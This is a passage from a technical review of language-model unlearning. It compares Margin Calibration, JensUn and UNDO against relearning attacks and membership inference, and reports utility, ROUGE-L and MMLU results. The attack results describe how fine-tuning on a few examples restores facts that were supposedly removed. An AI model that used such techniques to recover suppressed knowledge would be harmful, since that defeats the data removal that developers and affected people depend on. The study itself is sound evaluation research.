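$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa\,(m_\theta(t) - m_{\text{ref}}(t))}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the reference's margin for the same token and $\kappa = 5$. Its slope with respect to each margin is proportional to $\sigma(\kappa(m_\theta(t) - m_{\text{ref}}(t)))$. In the earlier example about Carmen Montenegro, the unlearned model had a margin of −1.6 and the reference −3.9. The term would therefore push at practically full strength. It would push at half strength once the margins were equal, and at less than 1 percent once the unlearned model was one unit below the reference.

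A KL term protects the rest of the model by keeping its predictions close to the reference model's on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Yin and colleagues chose unrelated text because retain answers share names and phrases with forget answers, so protecting the retain answers would cancel part of the push to forget. Training uses both terms alongside the unlearning method's own losses for 80 steps. It updates only an adapter and takes about 10 minutes on an 8-billion-parameter model.

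On the 1-billion-parameter model, Margin Calibration lowered the average ROUGE-L score after the usual 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18, with reductions for all fourteen unlearning methods. When the attack trained all the weights instead of an adapter, Margin Calibration lowered the average from 0.40 to 0.13. With the same settings, it lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.21 on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family.

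TOFU's model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on average, a loss of about 60 percent. Both figures come from the same evaluation code. The paper's main table suggests a drop from 0.44 because the researchers used different code for the models before and after. The KL term helped preserve utility, which averaged 0.149 across five of the methods with the term and 0.091 with the added forget term alone. For the same methods, ROUGE-L after the attack was 0.184 with the KL term and 0.157 without it.

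MMLU accuracy held up better on larger models:

| Model size | Methods with little change | Largest losses in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Nine of fourteen lost at most 0.064 | RMU 0.468 to 0.268, SAMNPO 0.475 to 0.256, CRNPO 0.480 to 0.287, SimNPO 0.479 to 0.347, GradDiff 0.469 to 0.381 |
| 3 billion | Eleven of fourteen stayed within 0.02 | JensUn 0.614 to 0.428, CRNPO 0.616 to 0.564, SAMNPO 0.617 to 0.580 |
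| 8 billion | Eleven of fourteen stayed within 0.03 | JensUn 0.669 to 0.235, CRNPO 0.671 to 0.569, RSNPO 0.553 to 0.501 |

SAMNPO, CRNPO and RSNPO are variants of NPO designed to resist relearning. JensUn's final score on the largest model is slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

At 8 billion parameters, eleven of the fourteen models would meet a floor of 95 percent of their previous MMLU accuracy. But MMLU only compares the probabilities of four given options, so a model can score well without being able to write a sensible sentence. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, the GradDiff model scored 57.5 percent on MMLU, close to the original model's 59.6 percent, but its win rate against the original was only 0.22. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the GradDiff model's reply better, with ties counting half, so 0.5 would mean equal quality.

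### When should the extra training stop?

Utility might have dropped only because 80 steps are too many. Yin and colleagues tested this on five methods by trying shorter runs, larger weights on the KL term, and a rule that stops training once the margin gap reaches −2, −5 or −10. Each cell gives TOFU utility, then ROUGE-L after the attack (lower ROUGE-L means less recovery).

| Setting | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | UNDIAL | CRNPO |
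|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (80 steps, KL weight 0.05) | 0.109, 0.158 | 0.211, 0.246 | 0.179, 0.025 | 0.207, 0.282 | 0.040, 0.206 |
| 20 steps | 0.000, 0.201 | 0.138, 0.293 | 0.005, 0.239 | 0.151, 0.374 | 0.023, 0.241 |
| 40 steps | 0.000, 0.029 | 0.130, 0.279 | 0.032, 0.035 | 0.229, 0.311 | 0.058, 0.234 |
| KL weight 0.2 | 0.221, 0.049 | 0.198, 0.282 | 0.163, 0.187 | 0.198, 0.286 | 0.092, 0.172 |
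| KL weight 0.5 | 0.105, 0.027 | 0.242, 0.286 | 0.085, 0.015 | 0.222, 0.270 | 0.100, 0.216 |
| Stop at gap −2 | 0.000, 0.222 | 0.183, 0.271 | 0.079, 0.191 | 0.233, 0.292 | 0.076, 0.212 |
| Stop at gap −5 | 0.000, 0.272 | 0.236, 0.269 | 0.002, 0.216 | 0.197, 0.262 | 0.091, 0.223 |
| Stop at gap −10 | 0.000, 0.102 | 0.212, 0.257 | 0.010, 0.221 | 0.232, 0.275 | 0.042, 0.217 |

Stopping GradDiff early did not preserve its utility, which was zero in all five shortened runs but 0.109 after the full 80 steps. Most of the damage therefore happens early, and later training repairs some of it. Two of the shortened runs showed less recovery than the full run, but those models had no utility left. NPO and SimNPO had higher utility and less recovery after 80 steps than after 20 or 40, so stopping them earlier would have lowered utility and made the edit shallower.

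Raising the KL term's weight from 0.05 to 0.2 helped GradDiff much more, doubling its utility and reducing recovery from 0.158 to 0.049. CRNPO also improved on both measures. But the same change made SimNPO's edit much easier to undo, so Yin and colleagues kept 0.05 as the default.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. UNDIAL finished with a gap of +1.8 under the default settings, so the stopping rules may never have ended its runs early. If they didn't, its three runs with stopping rules were repeats of the default run, yet utility across the four runs ranges from 0.197 to 0.233, and recovery from 0.262 to 0.292.

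Yin and colleagues attribute much of the damage to unlearning's push on ordinary words. They multiplied the push on each token by one minus the probability that the reference model gives it. This almost removes the push on predictable words such as "in the genre of" but keeps it on words such as "Historical". With NPO, utility rose from 0.211 to 0.290, while ROUGE-L after the attack rose only from 0.246 to 0.282. CRNPO's utility also rose, and UNDIAL improved on both measures.

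GradDiff and SimNPO lost utility with this change because their original forget losses still apply to every word. When the researchers removed GradDiff's original forget loss and kept the added terms, ROUGE-L after the attack rose from 0.158 to 0.296. Much of the edit's apparent depth therefore came from the original loss rather than from the added terms.

### Are garbled answers a sign of removal?

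Yin and colleagues illustrate the result with a question about the name of an author born in Taipei in 1991. The correct answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The GradDiff model answered "Chen Wei", but after the relearning attack it gave the correct name. After Margin Calibration, the model produced only question marks and quotation marks. The attack restored its ability to write in sentences, but the model still didn't give the name. It replied that the author's name was not provided, and mentioned a book called "The Leadership Blueprint".

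The garbled answer is evidence of damage, since the retain-only reference would presumably have written a fluent sentence with a wrong name. The reply after the attack is better evidence of forgetting, because the model could write fluently again and still did not produce the name. But this is a single example, and the average scores suggest that many of the models remained damaged. After the attack, the models averaged 0.18, half of the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for a larger model that had never seen TOFU. Models that had lost only the facts should have scored higher.

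A model too damaged to answer anything gets a perfect score for robustness. After Margin Calibration, the 8-billion-parameter JensUn model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.000 after the attack, but its TOFU utility was also 0.000 and its MMLU accuracy was at chance.

Stronger attacks recovered more in several cases. RMU's score after Margin Calibration rose from 0.026 to 0.320 when the attacker had 100 forget examples instead of 50. SimNPO's rose from 0.025 to 0.272 when the attacker quadrupled the adapter's rank, although training all the weights on 50 examples gave only 0.044. Margin Calibration helped NPO less as the attacker used more data. It lowered NPO's score from 0.348 to 0.246 with 20 examples, but only from 0.357 to 0.310 with 100.

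The attack can also undo the change in the margins. Before the attack, the margins of the GradDiff and NPO models were on average 91 and 4.0 below the reference. In a separate measurement, the attack with 20 examples raised the margin by 102 for GradDiff and 7.2 for NPO, increases about as large as the initial gaps. The two measurements use different samples, so they don't show that the models ended above the reference.

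Unlearning aims to match the reference, so gaps this far below zero are a problem. The average gap across the fourteen methods was −30.8. A gap of that size makes the correct token about 24 trillion times less likely, relative to the most likely other token, than under the reference. Only two of the fourteen models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, and one of them, CRNPO, had a utility of 0.040.

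The excess forgetting also makes the forget set easy to identify. A simple membership-inference attack had an average AUC of 0.85 before Margin Calibration and 0.17 after it. An attacker who reverses the guesses gets an AUC of 0.83, and so can identify which texts the models were trained on almost as well as before.

Margin Calibration slows relearning, but the results don't show that it removes the knowledge. The main version also requires the retain-only reference, which a developer would not normally have. A version that uses the original model instead had nearly the same average ROUGE-L after the attack, 0.20, but its utility fell to 0.07.

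### JensUn

JensUn trains the model to give a refusal, such as "No idea", instead of the forgotten answer. Its loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

This value lies between 0 and $\log 2$, so training can't lower the loss indefinitely, whereas gradient ascent can. On the forget set, $P$ is the model's prediction and $Q$ puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal. On the retain set, the same divergence keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

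*Unlearning That Lasts* argues that the start of training matters as much as the bound. If the refusal token has probability $q$, the sizes of the gradients with respect to the logits, adding up absolute values, are

$$2(1-q) \ \text{ for KL}, \qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \ \text{ for JSD}.$$

At $q = 0.001$, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at first, so KL training makes large changes before the retain loss counteracts them. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the push starts close to zero, grows as the refusal becomes more likely, and fades as $q$ approaches 1. Because it starts small, the retain loss can take effect before the changes become large. In the paper's training runs, the KL version lost utility early and did not regain it, while JensUn's utility stayed steady.

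The main test used Less Prominent Facts, a dataset with 100 questions whose answers the model should forget. They cover five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. The researchers chose facts that Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining and that are hard to guess. They asked each question in 15 additional ways, with and without other questions before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered at least one version of 76 percent of the questions.

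The default run lasted ten epochs, or 200 steps, and used five paraphrases of each question. The researchers then doubled the run to 400 steps for several methods. For the relearning attack, they trained each model for 600 steps on unrelated facts or on the retain set. Each cell in this table gives the result for 200 steps of unlearning, then for 400.

| Method | Win rate | Forget accuracy before attack (%) | After training on unrelated facts (%) | After training on the retain set (%) |
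|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.22, 0.15 | 2, 1 | 51, 48 | 53, 53 |
| RMU | 0.37, 0.36 | 12, 11 | 14, 14 | 24, 23 |
| KL to a refusal | 0.36, 0.38 | 1, 2 | 40, 43 | 51, 51 |
| JensUn | 0.48, 0.53 | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 23, 3 |

Doubling the run made a large difference only for JensUn. GradDiff lost more utility and remained just as easy to undo. JensUn's forget accuracy before the attack was 0 percent after 200 steps and 1 percent after 400, which would not have revealed the improvement, and a developer who picked the lowest score would have kept the shallower 200-step model.

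The KL version's loss also has a lower bound, but its edit was easy to undo, so a lower bound alone isn't enough to produce this result. The learning rate may be part of the explanation. The researchers tuned it separately for each method and used $10^{-5}$ for JensUn but only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the KL version, so JensUn could change the weights faster. But GradDiff also used $10^{-5}$, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

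Raising the learning rate or the weight on the forget loss is a simpler way to lower forget scores, but the paper reports that it often breaks the model. Gradient ascent on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, is an extreme case. When the researchers raised the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to $7 \times 10^{-8}$, accuracy on the forget questions fell from 69 to 2 percent. At the higher rate, accuracy on the retain questions was also 2 percent, compared with 61 percent for the original model.

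JensUn also lowered accuracy on retain questions, from 60.1 to 56.0 percent after 200 steps. The model refused or repeated refusal words in 4.2 percent of its answers to retain questions used in training. This rate was highest for questions close to a forgotten topic, and was 9.0 percent for those related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

*Unlearning That Lasts* calls this forgetting almost irreversible in its title. In one of the harder tests, the researchers made the model forget 20 questions about the Salem witch trials, then trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on 2 questions recovered none of the other 18 answers, training on 5 recovered 1 of 15, and training on 10 recovered 1 of 10. Forget accuracy also stayed at 0 percent when they rounded the 400-step model's weights to 8 or 4 bits.

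Yin and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their JensUn model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.447 after relearning. But the two experiments are very different.

| | *Unlearning That Lasts* | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Forget set | 100 questions about real facts, learned in pretraining | 400 questions about invented authors, learned in fine-tuning |
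| Before the attack | 1% of facts recalled after 400 steps | Extraction strength of 0.680 |
| Attack | Training on unrelated facts, the retain set or part of the forget set | Training an adapter on 20 forget examples |
| After the attack | 3% recalled after training on the retain set | ROUGE-L of 0.447 |

JensUn had hardly unlearned anything in the TOFU experiment, so there was little for the attack to reverse. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models had the same problem. This may be because JensUn starts slowly. If the chosen refusal is very improbable at first, a run can end before the push is large enough to matter. The score of 0.447 therefore shows that JensUn can fail to unlearn with settings that don't suit the task, but it isn't evidence that JensUn's forgetting is reversible.

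The claim of near-irreversibility is still too broad. It rests on one model and five topics, and the longest attack using two of those topics recovered 9 of the 60 facts from the other three. Without a retain-only reference, we can't tell how many of the nine a model that had never learned them would have picked up. Larger unlearning tasks may also be harder. When the researchers raised the number of people to forget on RWKU from 10 to 20 without changing the settings, accuracy on the forget questions rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent.

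### UNDO

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether perfect behavior guarantees a deep edit. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the capability to forget. They also trained a reference model on the English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

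The copy still relearned Korean much faster than the reference did. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same predictions, and this second copy relearned Korean about as fast as the reference. They found the same difference when the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The two copies gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from what the first copy's weights still contained.

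Selecting a checkpoint by its outputs cannot show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, even if those outputs perfectly match the retain-only reference. Training a model to imitate the reference has a related limit, because once the predictions match, the loss has almost no gradient left, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

Distillation trains a new network to copy another model's outputs. In practice, a developer has no retain-only reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They produced these with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget text. To test relearning, they trained each model on forget data for 500 steps at several learning rates and counted the strongest result. The new networks relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some came close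 to the reference.

The quality of the teacher affects how well distillation works. In the arithmetic experiment, the MaxEnt teacher got 80 percent of the retain problems and 1.3 percent of the forget problems right. The RMU teacher got 62 and 6.8 percent, and the network distilled from it resisted relearning less well. A developer therefore still has to choose a good checkpoint before distillation, although the unlearning in that checkpoint doesn't have to be deep.

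Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is a random set of starting weights, the damaged copy is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the amount of noise. Lee and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its random value is 0.20. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that shrinking can also work without noise. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the copy.

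With $\alpha = 0$, the copy is the unlearned model, which relearns quickly. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it is a new random network, which relearns slowly but needs the most training. Between these settings, more resistance to relearning requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining used.

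It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For a large model, this could matter more than the saving in compute.

UNDO resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion, which adds noise to an image classifier and then repairs it on the retain set. UNDO's repair step uses unlabeled data and the unlearned model's predictions, so it can draw on much more text than a small retain set provides. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. But the comparison with retraining comes from small models and broad skills, so it doesn't show whether UNDO would remove a particular person's biography equally well.

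### The price of a deeper edit

| Method | Gain in resistance | Effect on utility | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin Calibration | ROUGE-L after attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18 on average | TOFU utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 | 80 steps, about 3 minutes on a 1-billion-parameter model |
| JensUn, 400 steps instead of 200 | Forget accuracy after training on the retain set fell from 23% to 3% | Win rate went from 0.48 to 0.53 | 200 steps, probably about 15 minutes on two graphics processors |
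| UNDO, strongest setting | As resistant as a model retrained on filtered data | Depends on the unlearned model used as teacher | 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining |

These gains are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models, forget sets and attacks. UNDO comes closest to demonstrating removal, since a model treated with it relearned the capability at the same speed as a model that had never learned it. Neither of the other methods has passed a similar test.

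JensUn's longer run shows that a deeper edit doesn't have to reduce utility, at least on a small set of facts. Margin Calibration takes little compute but greatly reduces utility. Some of that loss looks avoidable, since a different KL weight doubled GradDiff's utility and made its edit harder to undo. Yin and colleagues think the rest comes from the pressure to forget, because forget and retain answers depend on many of the same weights.

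UNDO's main drawback is the compute it needs, rather than lost utility. For a full-sized language model, 60 percent of the compute used for retraining is still far too much for one person's deletion request. But developers often distill large models into smaller ones anyway to make them cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer who unlearns the large model before distilling it would get much of the added resistance for little more extra compute than the unlearning run takes.
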